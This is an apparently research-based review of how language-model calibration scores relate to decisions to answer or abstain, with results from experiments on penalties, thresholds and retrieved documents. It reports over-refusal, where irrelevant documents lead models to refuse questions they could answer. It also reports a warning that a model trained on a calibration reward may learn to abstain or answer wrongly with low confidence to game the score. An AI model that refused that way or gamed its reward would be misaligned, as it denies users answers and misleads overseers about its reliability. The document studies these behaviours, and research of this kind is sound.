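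Temperature scaling usually preserves the ranking of answers by confidence, but it can change that ranking when confidence is the probability of the top option out of several. For example, a model might give the four options of one question probabilities of 0.55, 0.45, 0 and 0, and those of a second question 0.60, 0.133, 0.133 and 0.133. With T = 2, the top probability falls to 0.53 on the first question and to 0.41 on the second, where the other three options all gain probability. The first answer now ranks above the second, and AUROC could change slightly. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes such reordering as possible in theory but rare in practice.

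Other methods of correcting calibration can make confidence scores worse at ranking answers. Histogram binning replaces each confidence score with the accuracy of its bin, which may leave only about ten distinct values. In tests on classifiers with many categories, *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that a version of this method gave the best calibration overall but lowered AUROC in most cases, because it removed the differences in confidence between answers in the same bin.

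Recalibration can still change how many questions a system with a fixed threshold answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 2, and declining scores 0. The system should then answer only when its confidence is above two-thirds. With the uncorrected confidence of 0.692, it answers the middle group, gets 18 right and 12 wrong, and loses 6 points. Temperature scaling lowers that confidence to 0.6, so the system declines those questions and avoids the loss, even though the ranking of the questions is unchanged.

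### Three ways of declining with the same confidence

Suppose the model can now answer or abstain on each question, using the calibrated confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Under the usual scoring rule with an error penalty of 3, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%.

| Questions the model answers | Right / wrong | Abstention rate | Score per question |
|---|---|---|---|
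| All 100 | 60 / 40 | 0% | −0.60 |
| The 40 with confidence 0.9 | 36 / 4 | 60% | +0.24 |
| The 30 with confidence 0.2 and 10 of those with 0.6 | 12 / 28 | 60% | −0.72 |

If a researcher collects an answer and a confidence for every question before the model is allowed to decline any, every row has the same four scores, with an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0.156, an AUROC of 0.825 and an AUARC of 0.81. But once the model can decline, the results range from the best possible score to one worse than never abstaining. Reporting the abstention rate as well wouldn't distinguish the last two rows, since it is 60% in both.

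No sensible system would deliberately answer the questions in the bottom row, but weaker mismatches between confidence and the decision to answer do occur. Ghosh and colleagues asked models to state their confidence from 0 to 100. In a separate prompt, the models could answer or pass, gaining 1 point for a correct answer and losing 2 for an error. Of 15,000 stated confidences, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and in 26.8% of those cases the model still passed. The rank correlation between stated confidence and the decision was −0.07.

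That correlation would have been weak in any case, because the models' stated confidence hardly varied. Many of the passes may have been good decisions, since these small models were often wrong. But a calibration score for the stated confidence would have been little help in predicting which questions the models passed on.

### Which questions enter the score

When a model can decline to answer, researchers have to decide which questions its calibration score covers. They can force it to answer every question, as in the example above. The score then doesn't depend on the model's willingness to abstain, which makes comparisons easier, but it includes answers that users would never have seen.

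Scoring only the answers the model gives is closer to a user's experience, and Wang and colleagues compute ECE this way. But if the model changes which questions it declines, the score is then computed on a different set of questions.

This can reverse the ranking of the policies in the table. The model that answers only its 40 surest questions has the same confidence on all of them, so its AUROC on those answers is 0.5. The model that answers its least certain questions still varies in confidence and scores 0.68. AUROC ranks the second policy, which loses 0.72 points per question, above the first, which gains 0.24, because declining well removed the differences in confidence that AUROC relies on. The Brier score on the chosen answers does favour the better policy here, at 0.09 against 0.18.

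A model that gets better at choosing which questions to decline can also end up with a worse ECE. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 0.7 on every question, and it is right on 90% of the easier half and 50% of the harder half. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so its ECE is 0. It then starts to decline the harder half, using some cue that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Its remaining answers are 90% accurate but still have a confidence of 0.7, so its ECE rises to 0.2. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and declining scores 0, its average score per question rises from −0.20 to +0.30.

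If the model had declined the easier half instead, its remaining answers would have been 50% accurate at a confidence of 0.7. ECE would again be 0.2, but the average score would have dropped to −0.50. A rise in ECE after a change in abstention therefore doesn't show whether the change was good or bad. It helps to know the direction of the gap, but ECE uses only its absolute value. In this example, the model is underconfident on its remaining answers under the better policy and overconfident under the worse one.

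Comparing calibration scores from different sets of questions can mislead even when no model declines to answer. In Ghosh and colleagues' full test data, verbal confidence was available for 1,166 questions and sampling agreement for 2,451. With 15 bins, the ECEs were 0.036 for verbal confidence and 0.043 for sampling agreement, too close to tell apart. On the 842 questions that also had a reading from the probe, they were 0.037 and 0.070.

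### Giving abstentions a confidence

A researcher can also keep abstentions in the calculation by giving each one a confidence and marking it right or wrong. But an abstention contains no answer, so it's unclear what the confidence refers to. A confidence of 0 might mean any answer would have been wrong, and a confidence of 1 might mean abstaining was certainly right. The same behaviour can therefore have a very good or very bad expected calibration error (ECE), depending on these choices.

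In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) on retrieval-augmented generation, using questions from two public datasets. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up passages and a language model answers from them. Each question came with four different sets of five passages: all supportive, a mix of supportive and unhelpful, none containing the answer, and four unhelpful passages plus one that Setiawan had edited to support a wrong answer. The models should answer when given either of the first two sets and abstain when given either of the last two.

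One of the five policies in the study asked the model to answer once from the passages and once from memory. If it abstained when reading the passages, the system abstained. If the two answers conflicted and the answer from memory had a stated confidence of at least 50 out of 100, the system also abstained. In both cases it recorded a confidence of 0. Averaged over models and datasets, the results were:

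| Passages | ECE |
|---|---|
| Supportive | 0.141 |
| Mixed | 0.142 |
| Answer missing | 0.950 |
| Misleading | 0.948 |

Setiawan's definitions change how to read these figures, which at face value suggest good calibration when the evidence is good and almost total failure when it is not. Setiawan computes ECE over all replies, including abstentions, in ten equal-width bins. Abstaining counts as correct when the evidence is missing or misleading and as incorrect otherwise. Setiawan states this rule for a related ranking score, and the ECE values fit it. The formula also compares accuracy with each bin's midpoint instead of the average confidence inside the bin.

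A confidence of 0 falls in the bin from 0 to 0.1, whose midpoint is 0.05. When the answer was missing, the policy correctly abstained almost every time, so accuracy in that bin was close to 1. The gap was 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, the figure in the table. ECE was near its maximum because the system assigned a confidence of 0 to decisions that were nearly all correct. If it had recorded a confidence of 1 for the same abstentions, ECE would have been about 0.05.

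The low ECE of 0.141 for supportive passages is also misleading. Abstaining is wrong on these questions, so a confidence of 0 appears accurate and adds a gap of only 0.05. The policy abstained on about two-thirds of them, which pulled the average down, so the gap on the questions it did answer must have been roughly 0.3. It also abstained on half of the questions that the model answered correctly when simply instructed to abstain if the passages were insufficient. The policy's ECE was therefore lowest where it abstained too often and highest where its behaviour was nearly perfect.

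Setiawan set confidence to 0 in only two of the five policies. The other three used the confidence the model reported, and their ECEs also rose when the evidence was missing or misleading, though less steeply. With the simple instruction to abstain, for example, ECE was 0.416 with supportive passages and 0.692 with the answer missing. These numbers are also ambiguous, because the prompt didn't specify whether the model should report confidence in its answer or in its decision to answer or abstain.

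If abstentions count as wrong answers, a model can also improve its calibration score by abstaining. A reply marked wrong with a confidence of 0 gets no penalty under the Brier score, the same as a correct answer with a confidence of 1. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that a model trained on such a score may learn to abstain or answer wrongly with low confidence on some questions.

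### What good calibration guarantees

If a confidence score is perfectly calibrated, a person who treats it as a true probability and picks the best action on that basis can't do better on average by reinterpreting the scores, whatever the decision. For example, with an error penalty of 3, a user who rejects answers with a confidence of 0.6 wouldn't do better on average by accepting them.

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, extend this to imperfect scores. They define calibration decision loss as the most that anyone could gain per decision if each confidence were replaced by the accuracy actually observed at that confidence. The maximum covers every decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1. They show that

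ECE² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × ECE.

A low ECE therefore limits the loss from trusting the score, whatever the score is used for. The actual loss is often much smaller than the limit. In Hu and Wu's example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the rest, but it rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. The ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% would make the same choices with the corrected forecasts, so they lose nothing from the miscalibration.

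The loss grows in proportion to the range of payoffs. When an error costs L points and a correct answer earns 1, the range is 1 + L, and Hu and Wu's upper limit becomes 2 × (1 + L) × ECE. A choice between answering and abstaining has a tighter limit. Miscalibration causes a wrong decision only if the stated confidence and the true accuracy lie on opposite sides of the threshold. The loss is then 1 + L times the distance from the true accuracy to the threshold, which can't exceed the distance from the true accuracy to the confidence. On average, the loss is therefore at most

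(1 + L) × ECE.

With an ECE of 0.05, trusting the model's confidence loses at most 0.2 points per question when L = 3 and 0.5 when L = 9. An ECE that is harmless in a pub quiz could be too high for a medical question.

These limits apply to the true ECE, which a researcher has to estimate from a finite test. Bairaktari and colleagues show that if every forecast in a test is a slightly different number, each one can be matched to its own outcome in hindsight, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster appears to have a large decision loss, however long the test. Binning solves this problem if the user rounds each confidence down to the edge of its bin before acting. The limit of 2 × ECE then holds, with ECE calculated from the rounded numbers. For the best estimate, the number of bins should grow roughly as the cube root of the number of answers, which suggests about ten bins for 1,000 answers.

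The guarantee also covers only the best use of the available confidences, which may not be very informative. With a penalty of 3, a user who trusts a constant confidence of 0.6 rejects every answer and scores 0. A user with the varied confidences accepts the 40 surest answers and scores 0.24 per question. Both sets of confidences have an ECE of 0, and neither user could gain by reinterpreting the numbers, but the second user has much better information.

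The Brier score captures this difference. Tan and colleagues build training rewards by adding up the scores from abstention tests with many different thresholds, and one choice of weights gives a reward based on the Brier score. In plain terms, suppose a system answers whenever its confidence exceeds t, and t varies evenly from 0 to 1. For each t, take the penalty that makes it the correct threshold, and divide the resulting score by 1 + L so that every test has the same range of payoffs. The system's average score is then

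(accuracy − Brier score) / 2.

The varied confidences give (0.600 − 0.156) / 2 = 0.222, and the constant gives (0.600 − 0.240) / 2 = 0.180. If two systems are equally accurate, the one with the lower Brier score does better on average over these thresholds, although it may do worse at a particular threshold.

Hu and Wu's limit and the Brier formula apply only when a model's confidence determines whether it answers.

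## Does a model decline more often when errors are said to cost more?

If a model's confidence determined whether it answers, a larger stated penalty for errors would raise the confidence it needs to answer, and it would decline more questions. Experiments that state the scoring rule in the prompt and vary only the penalty have had conflicting results. In one experiment, four leading commercial models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but in two others that used different models, abstention hardly changed.

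### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

In one such experiment, called RiskEval, Wang and colleagues gave models the usual scoring rule, in which an error loses L points and abstaining earns 0. They varied L from 0.1 to 100, which moves the threshold from 0.09 to 0.99, and changed nothing else in the prompt. They also asked for a numeric confidence but didn't mention the threshold, so a model could follow the rule only by working it out from the penalty.

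The experiment tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions ranged from easy to extremely hard and came from GSM8K (school mathematics problems), GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The models rarely abstained, and their abstention rate barely changed as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. At penalties of 10 or more, all ten models had negative average scores on the two harder sets, although abstaining on every question would have scored 0.

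Stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, and it shouldn't, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. A second version of the prompt told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if they were not confident enough, but this made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues used only 128 questions at each penalty for two of the three sets, so they could have missed a shift of a few percentage points, but the rule calls for much larger shifts.

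To compare each decision with the model's own confidence, they defined two measures. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model did what the threshold rule prescribes for its stated confidence. Normalized regret measures how far wrong the other decisions were:

normalized regret = |confidence − t| if the decision breaks the rule, and 0 if it follows the rule.

Suppose a model answers with 80% confidence when the penalty for an error, L, is 10 points. If that confidence is accurate, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, which is 1.2 points less than it would get by abstaining. Dividing this loss by 1 + L, or 11, gives 0.109, the distance from 0.8 to the threshold of 0.909. The division keeps large penalties from dominating the average.

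Policy consistency also limits how often a model can have abstained when its confidence was below the threshold, because the score counts every such abstention. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's policy consistency on GPQA Diamond was 0.005, so it made such abstentions on at most 0.5% of questions. The rule called for abstention on nearly every question, since the model's average stated confidence was only 0.675. On Humanity's Last Exam, the limit was 19% of questions.

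### When an overconfident model counts as consistent

Policy consistency compares a model's decision with its stated confidence, without checking whether that confidence was justified. At a penalty of 10, a model that answers 100 questions with 95% confidence in each has perfect policy consistency and no regret, even if only 20 answers are right and it loses 780 points. If it had stated 90% confidence in the same answers, its consistency would have been 0, although its behaviour and score would have been identical.

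On GSM8K, Gemma 3n, a small open model from Google, acted consistently with its stated confidence but was overconfident. At penalties of 10 or more, its stated confidence averaged 0.998, its policy consistency was 0.982, and its normalized regret was only 0.002. But only about 85% of its answers were right, and answering at these penalties requires an accuracy of at least 91% to be worthwhile, so it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen3-Next-Thinking had the lowest regret of the ten models, largely because its stated confidence averaged 0.935, but it still lost many points.

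The same property means that policy consistency can drop even when a model's behaviour stays the same. Wang and colleagues report that consistency is high at penalties up to 5 and drops abruptly from 10 upwards, which they take as a sign that the models' behaviour becomes unstable. The confidence threshold for answering is 0.833 at a penalty of 5 and 0.909 at a penalty of 10, and on Humanity's Last Exam five of the ten models had an average stated confidence between the two. If such a model answers everything, its answers follow the rule at a penalty of 5 but not at 10.

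Flat abstention is the more reliable result, because counting abstentions doesn't require a confidence score. It also makes it matter less that, as Wang and colleagues concede, verbal confidence may misstate what a model believes. If each model did follow the rule, using hidden probabilities it never reported, abstention could stay flat from a penalty of 0.1 to one of 100 only if almost none of those probabilities lay between 0.09 and 0.99. The model would have to be more than 99% sure of nearly everything it answered, including on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-4.1-mini got roughly 7% right. With probabilities that overconfident, following the rule would do users little good.

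### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues got a different result with larger commercial models. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, each with a scoring rule. The rule stated a threshold t of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 and gave that much credit for abstaining. In a fourth condition, with t = 0, they told the models never to abstain. Abstention rose with the threshold in all cases but one.

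The rule also improved the models' scores at the lowest positive threshold, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 point per error. This table uses that penalty. The first column is the score each model would get by answering every question, calculated from its accuracy when told never to abstain.

| Model | Answering everything | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
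| GPT-5 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models scored higher with the rule than without it, and Grok 4 gained the most. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below 0, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at 0.75 means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers a model gave were right. The models declined more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough, or not on the right questions.

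Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, but they can't rule out other explanations because they didn't collect a confidence score for each answer. A model could have overestimated its chance of being right, or it could have estimated that chance reasonably but compared it incorrectly with the threshold. They also note that the experiment wasn't a controlled comparison between models, since they used default settings throughout.

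A smaller test in the same paper shows that an instruction can sharply change how often a model abstains without requiring any such comparison. With no rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions. When the prompt told it never to abstain, it declined 1.5%. Its share of correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its share of wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed about the same, it got only about 9% of the extra questions right, compared with 43% of those it had answered without the instruction, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

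### Naming the reply "I abstain"

Moon separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of telling a model how to abstain. Moon gave the 12 open checkpoints 500 questions with no rule and under the rule from Kalai and colleagues, with t at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Moon then repeated all four conditions with the added line that limits replies to an answer or "I abstain". If the models followed the rule, abstention would rise from left to right in each row of this table.

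| Abstention rate | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 checkpoints, without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| 12 checkpoints, with the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B, with the line | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B, with the line | 30% | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| Phi-4 (14B), with the line | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

The line had a far larger effect than the threshold. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the checkpoints' average abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, even though the rule demanded more caution. An abstention rate above 90% leaves little room for an increase, but the models in the last three rows declined between 38% and 66% of questions with the line, and the higher threshold still added at most 3.4 points.

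Even without the line, stating a rule raised average abstention, from 4% with no rule to 24% at t = 0.5. But the checkpoints did not adjust to the number in the rule.

The wording of the rule mattered far more than that number. Moon tried several other prompts at the same threshold of 0.75. Abstention was 24% when the rule gave penalty points instead of credit for abstaining, 35% when it stated what to say and what each outcome earned, and 10% when it only told the model to answer if it was more than 75% sure. Abstention was 55% when the prompt had no threshold and just invited the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. A researcher could therefore conclude that the same models are cautious or reckless, depending on which prompt they tried.

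Moon can't tell which part of the added line increases abstention, because the line both names a way to abstain and forbids any other kind of reply. An instruction to keep the reply to a few words lowered abstention to 9%, which suggests that brevity alone doesn't cause the increase.

### Decisions that reverse as the threshold rises

An average can hide changes in opposite directions, so Moon also followed each question across five thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.99. Suppose a model gives itself a 40% chance of answering a question correctly. Under the rule, it should decline at t = 0.5 and at every higher threshold. If it declines at 0.5 but answers at 0.9, no single probability can justify both decisions. This check requires no confidence score, and it works even if the model's probability is inaccurate, as long as that probability stays the same across thresholds.

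Without the added line, such reversals occurred on 13.5% of questions on average, ranging from 1.4% to 40.1% across checkpoints. Moon notes that this could overstate the problem, because a higher stated threshold might change the model's estimate of its chance of being correct, and some decisions may be so close that any change in the prompt reverses them. The reversals rule out the possibility that the models compared a fixed probability with the stated threshold, but they don't show what the models did instead.

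With the line in place, reversals fell to between 0.2% and 7.6% of questions. These decisions are nearly consistent with the rule, but only if the checkpoints gave almost every answer less than a 50% chance of being correct. For the released version of OLMo 3, that would mean 483 of the 500 questions. When told never to abstain, the model got 32% of those 483 right, so low estimates would be reasonable for many of them. Across the 12 checkpoints, however, calibrated estimates would have put about 46% of answers above 50%, so a model using them would have answered far more questions.

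### Supplying the probability

Moon tried to isolate the comparison with the threshold by telling the models how likely their answers were to be correct. Each prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule. The model then chose between two lettered options, one for giving the answer and one for abstaining, and Moon measured the probability the model assigned to each letter.

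At stated probabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%, a model should give the answer when the threshold t is 0.5 and abstain when t is 0.9. At 20%, 40% and 95%, it should do the same thing under both thresholds. Moon measured how much the model's probability of giving the answer fell from t = 0.5 to t = 0.9 in the first group, and subtracted the fall in the second group. A model that followed the rule perfectly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0.

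The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. The measure is strict, because a model that shifts gradually around the correct threshold scores well below 1. But the average is also far below the 0.22 that Moon calculates for one plausible smooth curve. So a better estimate of their own accuracy would probably not be enough to make most of these checkpoints follow the rule.

The results are easiest to interpret for OLMo 3, whose choices depended heavily on the probability stated in the prompt. The choices of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 depended about as much on the model's own P(True) for the answer as on the stated probability, so some of their apparent failure may come from relying partly on their own estimate.

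When Moon posed the choice in the abstract, without the question or the answer, the average rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints rose from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. These checkpoints could apply the threshold to some extent in an abstract decision problem, but barely did so when given a real question.

Wu, Tam and colleagues had found a similar pattern in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), according to Moon. When told the rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions, frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would maximize their score. The models chose better when the decision was presented on its own, and when the experimenters split the task into answering the question, estimating confidence and working out the expected value. In an ordinary prompt, a model has to do all of this in a single reply.

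A model that does well on the isolated decision may not make it as well in the full task. Qwen3-14B (0.46) and Phi-4 (0.31) had the best scores in Moon's test, though each score comes from only 20 questions. Both are among the models in the table above whose abstention rose by about 3 points between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9.

### Paying for abstention instead of charging for errors

Researchers can also change the stakes by varying the reward for abstaining. In *I-CALM* (2026), Zong, Li and colleagues told the model the payoff for each of the three outcomes and asked for its confidence. Their full method adds five short principles about truthfulness, humility and evidence. Whenever the model abstained, a follow-up prompt made it give its best guess. They used these guesses to calculate how many errors the model had avoided by abstaining and how many of the questions it could answer correctly it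 had still answered.

With a reward of R for a correct answer, a penalty of L for an error and a reward of g for abstaining, answering pays better when

pR − (1 − p)L > g, or p > (g + L) / (R + L).

Zong and colleagues started with payoffs of 1, −1 and 0.4, which give a threshold of 0.7, then multiplied one payoff at a time by 100. The thresholds below are calculated from the formula. The results are for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts.

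| Payoffs: correct / wrong / abstain | Threshold | Would-be errors declined | Would-be correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 0.70 | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 0.01 | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 0.99 | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | none (always abstain) | 77.6% | 67.7% |

Making the penalty for errors 100 times larger had no visible effect. The reported figures, including the error rate among the answers given, imply that the model answered about 69% of questions with either penalty and about 43% with the larger reward for abstaining. Zong and colleagues conclude that the reward for abstaining affects the model's choices far more than the penalty for errors or the reward for correct answers.

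Even the larger response fell short of what the formula prescribes. When abstaining earns 40 points and a correct answer earns 1, a model should abstain even on questions it is certain about, yet GPT-5 mini still answered two in five questions. Its smaller response to the large penalty was worse, since a threshold of 0.99 also calls for abstaining on nearly every question.

The difference may arise because a reward of 40 makes abstaining the best of the three outcomes. A model could recognize this from the order of the payoffs, without estimating its chance of being right. With a penalty of 100, a correct answer still earns the most and an error the least, so the model has to weigh the penalty against that chance. The penalties in RiskEval and the rewards in Moon's prompts also left this order unchanged.

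GPT-5 mini abstained more with a penalty of 1 than with no penalty, at every reward for abstaining that Zong and colleagues tried. Since raising the penalty from 1 to 100 had little effect, this suggests that having a penalty matters more than its size. Moon proposes something similar about rewards, that offering credit for abstaining matters more than the amount. This would explain why Moon's checkpoints did not respond to the threshold, even though a higher threshold in their prompts also meant more credit for abstaining.

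### How confidence can matter when the penalty doesn't

Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's confidence predicts whether it abstains. In one model they also altered the internal signals that carry confidence, and its abstention rate shifted accordingly, so confidence is among the causes. These findings are largely compatible with the flat results above, because a model could decline the questions it is least confident about and still decline the same number whatever the penalty.

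In the experiment by Zong and colleagues, GPT-5 mini made almost the same choices about when to decline whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 or 100. With the penalty at 100, it declined 47% of the questions it would have got wrong and only 9% of those it would have got right, which is far better than chance.

Moon's checkpoints are an even clearer case. When the prompt included the line naming "I abstain", they answered only 7% to 9% of questions, and 81% to 84% of those answers were right. When told never to abstain, they were right on about 47% of all questions. The questions they answered when allowed to abstain were therefore ones they were unusually likely to get right, but the number they answered hardly changed with the threshold.

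The remaining disagreement is about how many questions models decline. Here too, Kumaran and colleagues found that the large models they tested abstained more as the instructed threshold rose, though without matching it. Several differences between the experiments might explain the disagreement.

Kumaran and colleagues computed confidence from token probabilities, while Wang and colleagues used the confidence models stated, which often sits near the top of the scale. Moon found that checkpoints answered only 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. When stated confidence hardly varies, as in the results from Ghosh and colleagues, its link to declining looks weak. This could explain why Kumaran and colleagues found a clear link between confidence and declining while Ghosh and colleagues found almost none. It can't explain why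 models decline about as often when the stated penalty for errors rises, because Moon, like Wang and colleagues, measured abstention by counting replies.

**Answer format and choice of prompt.** Kumaran and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used multiple-choice questions, and abstention rose in both studies. In the experiments where abstention stayed flat, most of the models wrote free answers. But the four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues also wrote free answers, and they abstained more as the threshold rose, so models can respond to the threshold without a list of options. It also seems to matter little whether the prompt states the threshold or gives a penalty from which the model must derive it. Kalai and colleagues saw similar performance with both versions in a small trial, and Moon's checkpoints abstained at similar rates under both. The wide range across Moon's prompts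 is a better reason for caution, because a researcher who tries several prompts and settles on one may have picked one that suits the models.

A model can be right to keep its abstention rate flat as the penalty for errors rises, if the questions are very easy or very hard for it. On GSM8K, a model that is right 99% of the time should answer nearly everything at any penalty below 99, and a model with almost no chance on a set of questions should decline them all at nearly any penalty. The abstention rate should change most when many answers have a middling chance of being right. Moon's questions were of about the right difficulty to show such a change, since the checkpoints got between 35% and 61% of them right when they had to answer, so difficulty doesn't explain the flat result there.

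**Model size.** The models that abstained more as the stakes rose were mostly large commercial ones. The best evidence that size matters is Moon's test, which used the wording from Kalai and colleagues on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the same question set. Like the frontier models, the four released checkpoints scored worse at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 than they would have by always abstaining, but none of the four abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75, whereas the frontier models did. Because the wording was the same and the questions were similar, the difference most likely comes from the models themselves, although small models also know fewer of the answers.

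Size can't be the whole explanation. Two models with 32 billion parameters, the largest that Moon tested, were as unresponsive to the threshold as the smaller ones. Several models that didn't respond to the penalty in RiskEval, such as Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, are much more capable than any of Moon's. None of these experiments gave the same questions and prompts to models from one family, ranging from small to frontier scale, so the role of size remains uncertain.

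## What makes a model decline besides doubt about its answer?

A language model can decline a question that it would have answered correctly under a slightly different prompt. Many models did this when Moon added a line to the prompt naming "I abstain" as a possible reply. Low confidence is one cause of declining, but the wording of the question, the documents supplied with it and the available replies can also cause it. A calibration score may not reflect any of these other factors, because researchers usually compute it under one fixed prompt, using questions that have a correct answer.

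### Questions that have no answer

"Who will win the 2050 World Cup?" has no correct answer yet, and "Why did Einstein fail mathematics at school?" assumes something that never happened. A model that answers either question as asked makes a different kind of mistake from one that misremembers a date. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether the same signals reveal both kinds. Wagner gave five open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, up to 300 questions each from the SelfAware dataset. Half of each model's questions had no definite answer.

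For each question, Wagner recorded two measures of token-probability confidence and a snapshot of the model's internal activity just before it began to reply. Simple classifiers then used either the confidence measures or the snapshot to predict whether the model's answer was right and whether the question had an answer at all. The ranges below cover the five models.

| AUROC for telling apart | Right and wrong answers | Answerable and unanswerable questions |
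|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Internal activity | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

Confidence predicted correctness moderately well but answerability poorly. Internal activity predicted answerability very well, and in the three largest models it also predicted correctness well, so the two signals don't simply have opposite strengths.

Despite the low figures for confidence, a low score did flag many unanswerable questions. But it flagged answerable questions that the model got wrong just as often, and the models got 58% to 72% of the answerable questions wrong. On a standardized scale, the confidence of Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. A user would want to tell the last two cases apart, since looking up the answer helps only if there is one.

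The near-perfect figures for internal activity are also weaker evidence than they look, because SelfAware's unanswerable questions tend to cover different subjects from its answerable ones. A classifier that saw only the words of each question reached 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a collection of real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. On CREPE, wording alone gave an AUROC of 0.59, internal activity gave 0.69 to 0.78, and confidence gave 0.49 to 0.58, which is close to guessing.

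These are correlations, and a signal that a classifier can read may not affect what the model does. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B challenged none of 120 false assumptions from CREPE. When prompted to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of them, but it also challenged 57% of 120 questions that had none. One objection was that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic", although it is an antibiotic ointment. Qwen2.5-7B did no better than chance, challenging 76% of the questions with false assumptions and 78% of those without.

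Wagner then used the internal signal to choose 35% of the questions and added the instruction only to those. Llama challenged 42% of the false assumptions and 14% of the sound questions, compared with 26% and 20% when the same number of questions were chosen at random. The model's internal activity therefore contained information about which questions were faulty, but the model made little use of it when simply told to check.

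### Irrelevant documents

Retrieved documents can make a model decline questions that it could answer from memory. Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (AAAI, 2026), using Qwen models on Chinese questions and Llama models on English ones. They chose short factual questions that a single document could answer, and sampled each model's answers repeatedly to separate the questions it could answer reliably without retrieved documents from those it could not.

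They then varied the documents in the prompt. They made the irrelevant ones deliberately difficult by using a search system to pick passages similar to the question. One question was when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended. A model that knew the date (20 February) might reply "I don't know" after reading a passage about the monobob, a bobsleigh event that debuted at those Games.

Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B refused none of the questions it could answer from memory. With ten irrelevant documents, it refused 35.5% of those questions. When one of the ten documents contained the answer, refusals fell to zero. Only the documents changed, so this is good evidence that the irrelevant ones caused the refusals.

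The model also refused questions at nearly the same rate whether or not it could answer them from memory. With ten irrelevant documents, it refused 35.5% of the questions it could answer from memory, and the reported figures imply that it refused about 37% of those it could not.

Calibration would have been a misleading guide to how often the models refused. Irrelevant documents made both Qwen and Llama refuse more questions, including ones they knew well. Yet Zhou and colleagues found that the models were strongly overconfident in the answers they gave in this setting, which on its own would suggest too few refusals. For Llama's answers to the English questions, with confidence measured by agreement between samples, the Brier score worsened from 0.127 without documents to 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones.

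Zhou and colleagues call these refusals over-refusals because they expect a model to fall back on what it learned in training. That expectation doesn't suit every system. If a law firm wants answers based only on its own files, the model should say "I don't know" when the files don't contain the answer, even if it learned the answer in training.

### Training that improves refusal without improving calibration

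Zhou and colleagues then retrained Qwen2.5-7B in several ways to see whether better refusals came with better calibration. One method, R-tuning, trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong. Another, in-context fine-tuning, adds documents to the training prompts. In one version all the documents were irrelevant, and the model learned to answer if it knew the answer and decline if it didn't. The model learned to always answer in another version, which mixed relevant and irrelevant documents.

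The results below are for prompts with ten irrelevant documents. The second column is calculated from the reported figures. "Good outcomes" are correct answers plus refusals of questions the model could not answer from memory.

| Version of the model | Refused, of questions it could answer | Refused, of questions it could not | Good outcomes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.5% | 37% | 29.0% | 0.325 |
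| R-tuning | 67.8% | 76% | 45.7% | 0.408 |
| Fine-tuned on irrelevant documents | 27.0% | 58% | 62.0% | 0.216 |
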